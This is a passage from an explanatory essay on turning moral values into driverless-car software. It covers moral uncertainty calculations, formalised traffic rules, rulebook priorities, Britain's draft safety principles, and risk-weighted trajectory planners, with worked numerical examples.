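Still, someone has to decide who votes and on what. The researchers themselves ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives. Most of the distinctions between the 20 character types would presumably be illegal in Germany.

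Other writers think people can live with the disagreement. Kurt Gray, the psychologist who later tested equal treatment with Bigman, accepted that people hold conflicting values but told Science News that workable compromises were possible. He predicted that even if every driverless car protected its passengers, accidents would fall, because the cars wouldn't speed, drive drunk or text. The University of Twente's *UT philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora publish new article* describes the pair's argument that designers do best when they acknowledge diverse values.

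Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, think that law and personal choice already settle most of what a driverless car should do. Legislatures and courts have decided whether anyone may speed, tailgate or run a red light, and a car has to obey them whatever its owner prefers. The Etzionis would leave most of the remaining choices to owners. Owners could make some of these choices through settings, such as the car's following distance. But most people never change default settings, so the Etzionis also propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers a person's values from records of their behaviour. If someone buys recycled paper and donates to an environmental group, the bot might have their car use the air conditioning only on hot days.

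This is a reasonable account of a lot of driving, although everyday driving may raise larger ethical problems than the law has settled. It is a weaker answer to the second premise, which is about crash dilemmas. The Etzionis concede that neither the law nor the bot covers the most extreme dilemmas. For these, they recommend that the car choose at random whom to harm, with no-fault insurance to cover the damage. Half the time, a car on the bend that followed this advice would kill ten people to spare one passenger, and little in the surveys suggests the public would accept that. Robotaxi passengers also don't own the car, so "the owner's values" would mean the company's.

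### Acting on more than one moral theory

A company might be able to choose how its cars respond without first settling which moral theory is right. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim, who work on business ethics, have proposed that people who program driverless cars should take their moral uncertainty into account. In a simple version, the company assigns each theory a probability of being correct, called a credence. It multiplies each theory's score for an action by that theory's credence, adds the results and picks the action with the highest total.

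Suppose the company that makes the car on the bend takes two theories seriously. On the first, the car owes its passenger special protection and should stay on course. On the second, it should minimize deaths and swerve.

| | Credence | Staying | Swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimize deaths | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected score | | 2.4 | 4 |

The company thinks the theory against swerving is more likely to be true, but swerving still wins by 4 to 2.4 because more is at stake if the second theory is correct.

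This calculation treats a point on one theory as worth the same as a point on the other, and it isn't clear what could justify that. Adding 4 dollars to 10 yen requires an exchange rate, and neither theory provides one for its points. Suppose the company halves the second theory's scores, so that swerving gets 5 and staying on course gets 0. The theory's recommendations stay the same in every case. But the expected score for swerving drops to 2, so the car now stays on course and hits ten people. It does so whenever swerving scores less than 6 on the second theory.

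The company could put both theories on a common scale by giving each theory's best option 1 and its worst option 0. Staying would then win by 0.6 to 0.4. But with only two options and two theories that disagree, this method always picks the option favored by the theory with the higher credence. It leaves out the possibility that ten deaths matter much more than a broken duty to a passenger, which was the reason for using scores.

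Some moral theories can't be represented with finite scores. If a theory absolutely forbids killing the passenger, the natural score for a swerve that kills the passenger is minus infinity. Even a 1% credence in that theory would outweigh every other consideration, however many people were on the road.

The credences also need a source. TU Delft describes a model by Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus that builds moral uncertainty into an imagined AI system in charge of transport policy. They used a latent class choice model, which sorts people into groups by the pattern of their choices and estimates the size of each group. A group's size could serve as the credence in the theory its members seem to follow. But the share of people who accept a theory is not the probability that it is true, so by using group sizes the company would again be asking what people agree on.

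Methods for handling moral uncertainty let a company act before philosophers agree on which theory is right. But the company must first decide how likely each theory is to be right and how to compare the stakes across theories, and people who disagree about the theories will probably disagree about those judgments too.

### Does a compromise have to be exact?

Greene wrote that software engineers "don't have the luxury of vague abstractions", according to The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars*. He called for moral theories or training criteria precise enough to determine what rights people have, what virtue requires and which tradeoffs are just.

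Greene included training criteria, which allowed for cars that learn from examples. Newman describes a proposal for such cars by Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, who doubted that written rules would cover every circumstance. He suggested that people score the outcomes of simulated crashes as more or less ethical, and that cars learn from the scores. Nobody would have to write an exact rule, but the scorers would still have to prefer some outcomes to others. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that machine learning complicates the programming without changing the basic moral choice, since the same values should guide both written rules and training.

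The moral philosopher Daniel Callahan replied to Greene in a piece published by the Hastings Center, the bioethics institute he cofounded. He doubted that philosophers could deliver the precision Greene wanted, and he didn't think anyone needed it. He expected people to muddle through, as they always have. Buyers would refuse dangerous cars, manufacturers would try to build safe ones, insurers would charge more where the risks were unclear, and regulators would look hard for defects. The result would be messy, with "no algorithms", but he thought these groups' interests overlapped enough for democratic institutions to reach sensible agreements. Smith takes a similar view in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, and would accept some failures if that brought the larger benefits of automation sooner.

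Greene could reply that the car will run on an algorithm whether or not the public debate produces one. If the compromise doesn't cover what the car should do when ten people appear on the road, a programmer's choice will determine it, perhaps without the programmer noticing. In *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), two Carnegie Mellon philosophers accept that there is no unique right answer about which values a developer should prioritize, but insist that "some choice is required".

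However, exact code doesn't require an exact moral theory. Suppose the public settles on a vague compromise that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save many people, but not to save one. An engineer could write this as "swerve if there are at least *N* people on the road". Any *N* from 2 to 10 might fit the compromise, and the company could pick 5. Legislators do much the same when they set a speed limit of 50 km/h without proving that 50 is better than 49. To this extent Callahan is right, because people can stay vague about their values and still give the car a precise rule.

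Greene could still object that the choice of *N* matters to four pedestrians, who would live if *N* were 4 and die if it were 5. *N* would also apply in every car the company runs, whereas one driver's hesitation affects one crash. The company ought to be able to give the four pedestrians' families a reason for its choice. Lin asked for something like this when he told Newman that ethics in car design was about "showing your math". Callahan might not object to that, since he made transparency a condition of his compromise.

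Vagueness can also undermine the public debate that Callahan relies on. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that "safety" can mean protection from harm, robustness in bad conditions or the ability to recover from trouble, and that the word is vague when applied to different groups. Passengers and pedestrians could both vote for "safe" cars but mean different things by the word, and discover this only after a crash.

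The third premise is therefore partly right, because somebody has to choose *N*, and people can agree on a vague value without doing so. But choosing *N* is specifying the value, so the need to choose it supports the conclusion only if specifying is part of deciding, as Greene seems to have thought, rather than part of encoding.

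## Turning a stated value into an exact rule

To code the rule "swerve if there are at least *N* people on the road", an engineer only has to choose *N*. Most of the values people want driverless cars to act on are much less exact. For example, hardly anyone objects to a car that minimizes harm, but two engineers who agree on those words can write programs that would steer the same car in opposite directions.

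### What "minimize harm" leaves open

Suppose a car can't stop in time and has two paths left. Path A puts one person at a 10% risk of death, while Path B puts three people at a 4% risk each.

One engineer adds up the risks to get the expected number of deaths. The total is 0.10 on path A and 0.12 on path B, so her car takes path A. A second engineer wants to keep the greatest risk to any one person as low as possible. That risk is 10% on path A and 4% on path B, so his car takes path B.

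The first engineer could argue that if a fleet faced this situation 1,000 times, the first engineer's cars would kill about 100 people and the second engineer's about 120. The second engineer could reply that the person on path A would bear two and a half times the risk of anyone on path B, only because she happened to be alone.

A third engineer might minimize the chance that anyone dies. The answer then depends on how the three people's risks are related. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death on path B is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. If the three are in one car and will either all die or all survive, the chance is 4%.

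| What the car minimizes | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| Greatest risk to one person | 10% | 4% | B |
| Chance of any death, if fates are independent | 10% | 11.5% | A |
| Chance of any death, if all three live or die together | 10% | 4% | B |

These measures count deaths but not injuries. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) suggests measuring harm as the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. This avoids comparing injuries, but the same energy does more damage to a frail person than to a robust one. The paper also seems to add up the energy over everyone the car hits, in line with the first engineer's view, without giving a reason.

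The same problem affects many other terms. In 2024, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge published a list of value-laden terms that need technical specification before a driverless car can act on them. Germany's 2021 law contains at least two such terms, "harm" and "personal characteristics".

### A traffic rule before and after translation

Even traffic law, which should be easier to translate because legislators have already written it as rules, is imprecise. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues point out that the rules rely on vague concepts such as "maintaining safe distance", while a car's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations.

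Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues write in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic rules are vague because courts have to be able to judge cases with little evidence, which would often make precise rules useless to them. A driverless car, however, records the traffic around it, so it can check a precise rule from moment to moment.

Maierhofer's group translated a set of German motorway rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at every moment, at some moment or within a certain time. For each rule, they first collected the relevant statutes, treaties and court decisions. They then restated the rule in more exact ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Finally, they defined the terms the rule needed and combined them into a formula.

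Their plain-language rule on following distance is roughly as follows. A car must stay far enough behind the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or more of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has a fixed time to restore it. Slightly simplified, the translated rule is:

G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](starts cutting in) ⇒ keeps safe distance )

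G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". So the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last three seconds.

The formula still contains the words "safe distance", which the researchers defined with a second formula:

*d* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*) + *vt*

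Here *v* is the car's speed, *b* is how hard it can brake and *t* is its reaction time. *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and *c* is how hard that vehicle can brake. The first and last terms add up to the distance the car needs to stop, and the middle term is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking.

For their tests, the researchers set *b* at 10 metres per second squared, *c* at 10.5 and *t* at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, it would be 32 metres. If the vehicle ahead hit a stationary lorry and stopped dead, the middle term would disappear and the car would need 54 metres. The plain-language rule seems to cover that case, because it mentions vehicles that "suddenly stop", but the formula assumes that they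 stop by braking.

Engineers can measure how quickly a car reacts and how hard it brakes, but how rare an emergency it should be ready for depends on how much risk people will accept.

Other rules needed new definitions too. The researchers called the numbers below "user-defined parameters":

| Wording | Definition in the tests |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
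| Slow-moving traffic | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 30 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Abrupt braking, with no vehicle ahead | Slowing by more than 2 metres per second squared |
| Road wide enough for an emergency lane | At least 7 metres |

A definition can also leave out something that a court would take for granted. The translated rule against unnecessary braking covers only other vehicles. If a deer runs onto an empty motorway and the car brakes hard, the formula classes the braking as unnecessary. An engineer could fix this by adding animals, then fallen cargo, and then other cases as they arise.

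The researchers tested their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The distance rule was lenient because it assumed a short reaction time, and even more drivers would have broken it if the figure had been closer to human reactions. If the formulas match the law, most of these drivers broke it. A company therefore must choose whether its cars drive as the law requires or as other drivers expect. The researchers think strict compliance wouldn't have to disrupt traffic, because driverless cars react faster than people.

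Progress on the rest of the rulebook has been gradual. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compared earlier attempts and found no comprehensive set of translated traffic rules. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later translated German rules for junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites a work on exceptions to traffic rules and another that uses language models to translate the rules.

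### Ranking the rules

Even exact rules can conflict. If a parked van blocks the lane, a car may have to cross a solid line or stay where it is. Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless car company, developed "rulebooks" to handle such conflicts.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. The researchers advise against yes-or-no scores. If a 45 km/h limit scores 0 for obeying and 1 for speeding, a car that has to exceed the limit gets the same score at 50 km/h as at 80. A better score multiplies the time spent speeding by the amount over the limit.

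The rulebook also ranks the rules. When it ranks them all in a single order, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule first and uses the second rule only if they tie. This works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

Changing the order of the rules changes what the car does. In one experiment, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above staying in lane, the car crossed the line to leave enough space. When the order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close. The same ranking would affect whether a car leaves the cyclist the 1.5 metres they need.

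In another experiment, the researchers fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres away, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. The braking limit they had set made a collision unavoidable. When every collision counted equally, the planner steered the car into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. The researchers then ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than collisions that someone else caused. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane, which put the company in a better legal position but meant hitting the vehicle travelling the wrong way at a higher speed.

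Under strict ranking, no improvement on a lower rule can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one. If the top rule counted every risk to people, however small, the car would stay parked, since parking is always safer than driving. Somebody therefore has to choose a level of risk that counts as zero. The researchers also allow a weighted sum of two rules of equal rank, but then somebody has to choose the weights.

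Logic can show that values conflict without showing which one to give up. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan satisfies all of a robot's values. A rule to give up as few values as possible doesn't always settle the conflict. If a robot can satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", it gives up exactly one value either way. People have to supply a ranking that puts not killing humans above closing the door.

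Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Writing the rules therefore looks like a large but finite job, although the estimate doesn't include the work of getting the car to perceive what the rules refer to. They put human safety first but considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They thought national or global regulations should set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate, and that this decision "should not be up to engineers".

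### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain is trying to define safety through this kind of public process. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the principles must aim to make authorized driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

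British courts already use a very similar standard to judge careless driving. A court can look back at one manoeuvre and ask whether a careful driver would have done it, but the people who build a driverless car have to answer that question in advance.

The government published its draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The ten principles, listed in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, require cars to obey traffic law, respond to hazards, behave predictably and adapt to the weather, among other things. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the draft relies on observable behaviours instead of numerical targets.

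The sixth principle comes closest to "minimize harm". Under it, cars should seek to minimize risk to their occupants and other road users, and should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If a safety risk occurs, the car should seek to "minimise the potential for harm".

Suppose the person on path A is a cyclist and the three people on path B are in a car. Adding up the risks favours path A. Cyclists usually travel alone, so a fleet that always added up the risks might steer towards them more often than towards cars. The ban on disproportionate increases could rule this out, but the principle doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as disproportionate.

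In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne write that their law firm wanted the wording to require cars to take active steps to minimize risk, not just "seek to" minimize it. The firm also thought that "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounded weaker than the Act's standard. These changes would make the duty stricter, but an engineer would still have to choose between minimizing the total risk and limiting the greatest single risk.

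A principle about behaviour, without numbers, allows a regulator to object to bad driving that a numerical rule would miss. A regulator who checked only passing distances would have to approve a car that tailgates cyclists. But without numbers in the principle, the company must choose its own before it knows whether the regulator will accept them. techUK, whose members include technology companies, supports the focus on behaviours but also calls further guidance "vital in giving clarity".

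The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October, techUK expected the department to analyse the responses next. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* gives a target of the second half of 2027 for fully implementing the Act. In the meantime, companies can apply to run driverless pilots if they show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

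Parliament adopted the value in 2024, and more than two years later the government was still working out what it requires. Part of the delay was ordinary consultation, so it is only weak evidence that the value is hard to specify. But when Parliament adopted the phrase "careful and competent", it was unclear how much people agreed on its meaning. The government asked for evidence in 2025 and also commissioned research into what the public understands by "careful and competent" driving, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

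### Could any set of rules be enough?

A British regulator can hope to turn a stated value into an exact rule eventually, but some philosophers think this is impossible because morality can't be written as a set of rules.

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that however carefully people wrote down their moral outlook as rules, they would meet cases in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong to them. This could happen even if they hadn't changed their minds, because the rules had never captured everything they understood about how to act.

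One possible explanation is Jonathan Dancy's particularism, which holds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation can count against it in another. Stopping to let a pedestrian cross is considerate on a narrow street. On a road with two lanes in each direction, it can draw the pedestrian into the path of a car in the next lane whose driver can't see her. An engineer could add an exception for wide roads, but that exception would need its own exception for when traffic in the next lane has stopped too. If Dancy is right, the list of exceptions may never be complete.

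Patrick Lin raises a similar worry about driverless cars, saying that a sense of ethics is notoriously difficult to reduce to algorithms. In one of his examples, a car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit the car from behind, which would cause the car's passenger minor injuries. The car follows a sensible rule to avoid a collision if it safely can, and turns right. The truck then drives through the space the car left and kills some of the children.

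The argument against encoding has two premises. A car has to act on a finite program, and no finite set of rules gives the right action in every situation. If both are true, and the program amounts to a set of rules, no car will always do the right thing. But human drivers don't either, and governments still license them. To show that encoding a value is impossible in a sense that matters on the road, McDowell's supporters would also have to show that the remaining mistakes are too frequent or too serious to accept. The argument doesn't show how often the exceptions occur. It also applies most directly to rules people write, and less clearly to cars that learn from examples.

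Driving is a much narrower activity than living well. People invented lanes, traffic lights and rights of way so that strangers could coordinate without judging each situation from scratch. A company can narrow the task further by choosing where its cars drive, and the British draft would require cars to stay within the limits of their design. Restricting the roads reduces the number of exceptions but doesn't eliminate them, because cars still encounter things other than traffic. Censi and colleagues, for example, included "do not scare farm animals" among the rare cases in their estimate of 200 rules.

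Another reply is that general moral principles can be made exact. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, express three of them in formal logic. One is that an action should produce at least as much expected benefit as any other ethical option. They apply it to a driver who wants to join a busy road without waiting for a gap. Pushing in can be acceptable in countries where other drivers expect it and make room, but elsewhere it is dangerous, so the driver should wait. The same principle explains both answers, though a particularist might say that the same feature counts differently in the two places. Dancy could still reply that this principle will have exceptions too.

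Their braking example uses a different principle, respect for autonomy. A pedestrian runs out in front of a fast-moving car with another car close behind. Braking hard would save her but might cause a rear-end crash. Failing to brake would certainly kill or seriously injure her.

The principle forbids an action if the driver is rationally bound to believe that it conflicts with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. For a driverless car, the "driver" is whoever designed the software. Two plans are compatible if they pass this test:

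◇P(*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ ¬□P(*C* ∧ *D*)

*A* and *B* are the two people's actions, and *C* and *D* are their reasons. P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "the driver can rationally believe that", □ means "rationality requires the driver to believe that", and ∨ means "or". The plans pass if the driver can rationally believe either that both actions could happen together or that the two sets of reasons could never apply at once.

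Braking passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind will stop in time, even if this is improbable, so its occupant may be able to carry on as planned. Failing to brake doesn't pass, because the pedestrian can't carry out all her plans if she is dead or badly injured, and the driver's reasons and hers can clearly apply at the same time. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude, without using a survey or a table of weights, that the car should brake.

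However, an action passes this test whenever it might kill nobody, so braking would pass even if it had a 99% chance of killing the person behind. The car on the bend is also a problem for the test. Staying on course fails if it is certain to kill people, while swerving passes as long as the passenger might survive. If hitting the wall were certain to kill the passenger, both actions would fail, and this version of the principle would leave the car with no acceptable option.

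On paths A and B, nobody is certain to die, so both paths pass and the car has to choose between them using the principle about expected benefit. If only deaths matter, adding up the benefits selects path A. But in a footnote, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone could instead follow the philosopher John Rawls and argue for making the worst-off person as well off as possible, which would favour path B. They use the total partly to keep the explanation simple and partly because they think it is close enough for many practical purposes.

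## Writing values into a car's planning software

An engineer who has an exact rule still has to build it into the planner. She can write the value as a cost, which penalizes any path that violates it, or as a constraint, which rules those paths out. She can also give it a place in a strict priority order, as in nuTonomy's rulebooks. The choice hardly matters when the same path satisfies every value, but when values conflict, the same value can produce very different driving depending on which form she chose.

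### A slow cyclist beside a double line

Suppose a driverless car catches up with a slow cyclist on a road with a solid double line, which the car may not legally cross. It can squeeze past inside its lane, cross the line and leave plenty of room, or wait about a minute until the road widens. The engineer has an estimate of the collision risk for each option. She charges 1,000,000 points for a collision, 20 for crossing the line and 1 for each second of delay, so waiting costs 60. (All these numbers are invented.)

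| | Collision risk | Risk × collision cost | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cross the line | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Wait | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 60.1 |

The car crosses. If the engineer raises the penalty for crossing to 100, its total becomes 101 and the car waits. If she leaves that penalty at 20 but cuts the one for a collision to 100,000, the totals are 10 for squeezing past, 20.1 for crossing and 60.01 for waiting, so the car squeezes past. In all three versions the software takes account of safety, the law and the passenger's time, and gives a collision by far the largest penalty.

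Some of the numbers matter more than others. If the other values stay as in the table, the car crosses for any collision cost between about 202,000 and 44 million points, so the engineer could be wrong by a factor of four without changing the car's decision. But tripling the cost of crossing is enough to make the car wait.

Now suppose the engineer makes the double line a constraint, so the car can't cross it. The car waits because the penalty for waiting is 60.1 and the penalty for squeezing past is 100. But if the road doesn't widen for two minutes, the penalty for waiting rises to 120.1 and the car squeezes past. By insisting on the law, the engineer has moved the risk onto the cyclist. She can prevent this with a second constraint, which removes any path with a collision risk above 1 in 100,000. The car then stays behind the cyclist until the road widens.

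A priority order with collision risk at the top also makes the car wait, because waiting has the lowest risk of the three. As in the rulebooks, somebody would probably have to choose a level of risk to count as zero. If the engineer chooses 1 in 500,000, crossing and waiting tie on safety. The car then waits if the law is next in the order and crosses if the passenger's time is next.

### Should a traffic law be a cost?

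Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to work out which values suit which form. They started from optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for rockets, in which a controller chooses the inputs that minimize a cost function. For a car that should follow a path without jerking the wheel, the function is:

*J* = *C*₁ · Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C*₂ · Σ |*δ*(*i* + 1) − *δ*(*i*)|

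Here *e*(*i*) is the car's distance from the path at moment *i*, and *δ*(*i*) is its steering angle. A larger *C*₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car wander further from the path.

Although this formula isn't about ethics, a cost function works much like consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their outcomes. A constraint works much like deontological ethics, the view that some actions are wrong whatever their benefits. Gerdes and Thornton thought a car needed both.

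Their case against using only costs is partly mathematical. An engineer could weight hitting a pedestrian a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, but weights that far apart can make the controller unstable, with rapidly changing inputs or extreme actions. Such weighting is also a roundabout way to express a clear priority. The researchers therefore preferred to make avoiding collisions a constraint.

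Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint, so engineers use soft constraints. A soft constraint holds as long as some path satisfies it, and becomes a very large penalty when none does. Engineers can set priorities for emergencies by giving constraints different penalties. Gerdes and Thornton suggest an order modelled on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which the car's first priority is to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then anything else.

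This order is based on collisions, not injuries, because software can classify an object as a pedestrian much more easily than it can predict how badly that person would be hurt. The simplification can lead to a worse crash. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, imagines a pedestrian appearing in front of a car in a two-lane tunnel, where a car that always avoids pedestrians would swerve into an oncoming bus full of passengers. Gerdes and Thornton accept that their order won't always give the best outcome, but they expect unavoidable collisions to be very rare and think the public might accept some worse outcomes in return for clear rules.

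They argue that the car should treat avoiding collisions as a constraint but traffic laws as costs, because people don't drive as if the law were an absolute limit. Drivers go a little over the speed limit, roll through stop signs and cross a double line to get round a double-parked van, weighing the law each time against time, safety and the flow of traffic. Other drivers expect this. Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for everyone else to stop completely, which people often didn't do. If driverless cars obeyed every law rigidly, traffic would slow down and the public might reject the cars.

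The pair simulated a car whose lane is blocked by an obstacle. When both edges of the lane were hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, creating a bigger obstacle for everyone behind. When the penalty for crossing the centre line was small, as it might be where passing is legal, the car went round on the left, with the collision constraint to stop it if something was coming. Where the oncoming lane was too dangerous, the car could use the hard shoulder instead. Only the planner's weights and constraints changed between simulations.

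The simulations show that the method works, but not that software should treat traffic laws as costs. Drivers bend the law, but a company needs a further reason to program its cars to do the same. A driver who speeds can be fined, while a company decides once, for its whole fleet, how heavily the software penalizes crossing a line, and it earns more if trips are faster. Google had a better reason when it let its cars exceed the speed limit where driving more slowly would have been dangerous. That justifies breaking a law for safety, but it does less to justify breaking one to save a passenger a minute. Goodall points out, though, that nobody wants to sit behind a cyclist for miles because the car won't cross a line.

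Gerdes and Thornton themselves found the idea of a robot that systematically bends the law "somewhat unsettling". Gerdes has since given the law a larger role. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes work he did with Ford on what a car should do if a bicycle suddenly enters its lane. He now looks for the answer in traffic laws and in how courts interpret them. This may still allow a car to cross a line on the road if a court would excuse it.

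### What specialists said about the double line

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues put almost the same case to 18 specialists in automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry. Nearly all were from the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. In interviews, the researchers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, such as safety, legality, comfort and emissions.

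The specialists then watched a video of an automated car taking a commuter to an important meeting. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Crossing the solid double line is forbidden and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly gave legal and safety reasons. Some specialists also volunteered what the car *should* do, and only one, an expert in law, thought it should stay behind. Several thought it should overtake, arguing that a car close behind can make a cyclist uncomfortable and that slow traffic can lead to frustration, higher emissions and new risks. Safety was therefore a reason both for staying behind and for overtaking. One specialist pointed out that British drivers may overtake a cyclist who is going slower than 10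 miles an hour, so the law was less clear than the line on the road suggested. A planner that treated the line as a hard constraint would need that exception.

From these answers Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines:

- The car should always put safety first.
- If strict obedience to the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, provided that safety is "fully maintained".
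- The car should obey the law by default and depart from it only within limits and for a good reason.

This is close to Gerdes and Thornton's proposal to treat safety as a constraint and the law as a cost. But in the invented example, crossing the line is ten times as risky as waiting. If "fully maintained" means no extra risk at all, the car has to wait. If it means no significant extra risk, someone has to choose how much is acceptable, because the guidelines don't give a threshold.

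The study is better evidence of which reasons specialists consider than of what a car should do. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals and asked them for predictions. Several participants also assumed that the commuter would take the wheel and overtake, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

### A planner that tracks who bears the risk

In the cyclist example, a collision counts the same whoever is hurt. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates the risk to each person separately. Nature Machine Intelligence published it in 2023. Franziska Poszler told European Scientist that earlier approaches had reached a dead end because in many traffic situations every option broke some ethical principle. Risks come in degrees, so a planner can still compare options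 in those situations.

The planner runs in a loop. It generates many possible paths, sorts them into four levels of validity, scores those at the highest level available, and follows the one with the lowest score.

For each path, the risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely position and a spread of possible positions around it, and the planner uses these to calculate the probability of a collision. The planner takes the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole path.

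Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how sharply a collision changes a person's speed:

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) · √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

The two parties, A and B, have masses *m* and speeds *v*, and *α* is the angle between their directions. Suppose an 1,800 kg car at 45 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is travelling at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 28.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. A second formula, which the researchers fitted to American crash records, converts this change into a probability of serious injury, using different coefficients for people inside and outside vehicles. The model deliberately leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

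The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it and staying behind them would not, the car must stay behind, however much time it loses. If at least one path is acceptable, the planner scores paths on risk, comfort and progress towards the destination added together. If no path is acceptable, it scores them on risk alone. The maximum is a soft constraint, in Gerdes and Thornton's terms.

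The risk part of the score combines four other principles:

*J*_risk = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R

- ***J*_B** is the average risk across all road users, so it is lowest when the total is lowest.
- ***J*_E** is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- ***J*_M** is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1.
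- ***J*_R** discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

The weights *w* set how much each principle counts. In the earlier example, path A puts one person at a 10% risk of death, and path B puts three other people at 4% each. Among these four people, the average risk is 0.025 on path A and 0.03 on path B. Across the six possible pairs of people, the average difference in risk is 0.05 on path A and 0.02 on path B. The greatest possible harm is death on both paths, so *J*_M is the same. If nobody is responsible for the danger, the car takes path B when the weights are equal, and takes path A only if the weight on average risk is more than six times the weight on equality.

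*J*_M needs careful handling because it ignores probability. A harm of 0.5 with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening is a risk of 0.00005, but *J*_M would count it as 0.5, which would outweigh the other terms. Raising the harm to the power *γ* shrinks it. With *γ* at 10, the 0.5 becomes about 0.001, which is still about 20 times the risk. So *γ* is another number that looks technical but affects who is put in danger.

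The responsibility term is meant partly to discourage people from stepping in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop. If a collision could happen only because a pedestrian broke a traffic rule, the planner discounts the risk to that pedestrian. The discount never reaches 100%, because the car would then ignore that person's safety. The planner always slightly discounts the risk to drivers of motor vehicles, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road. The researchers acknowledge that responsibility can be more complicated. Someone who runs into the street may be careless or running for their life, and a planner can't be expected to know which.

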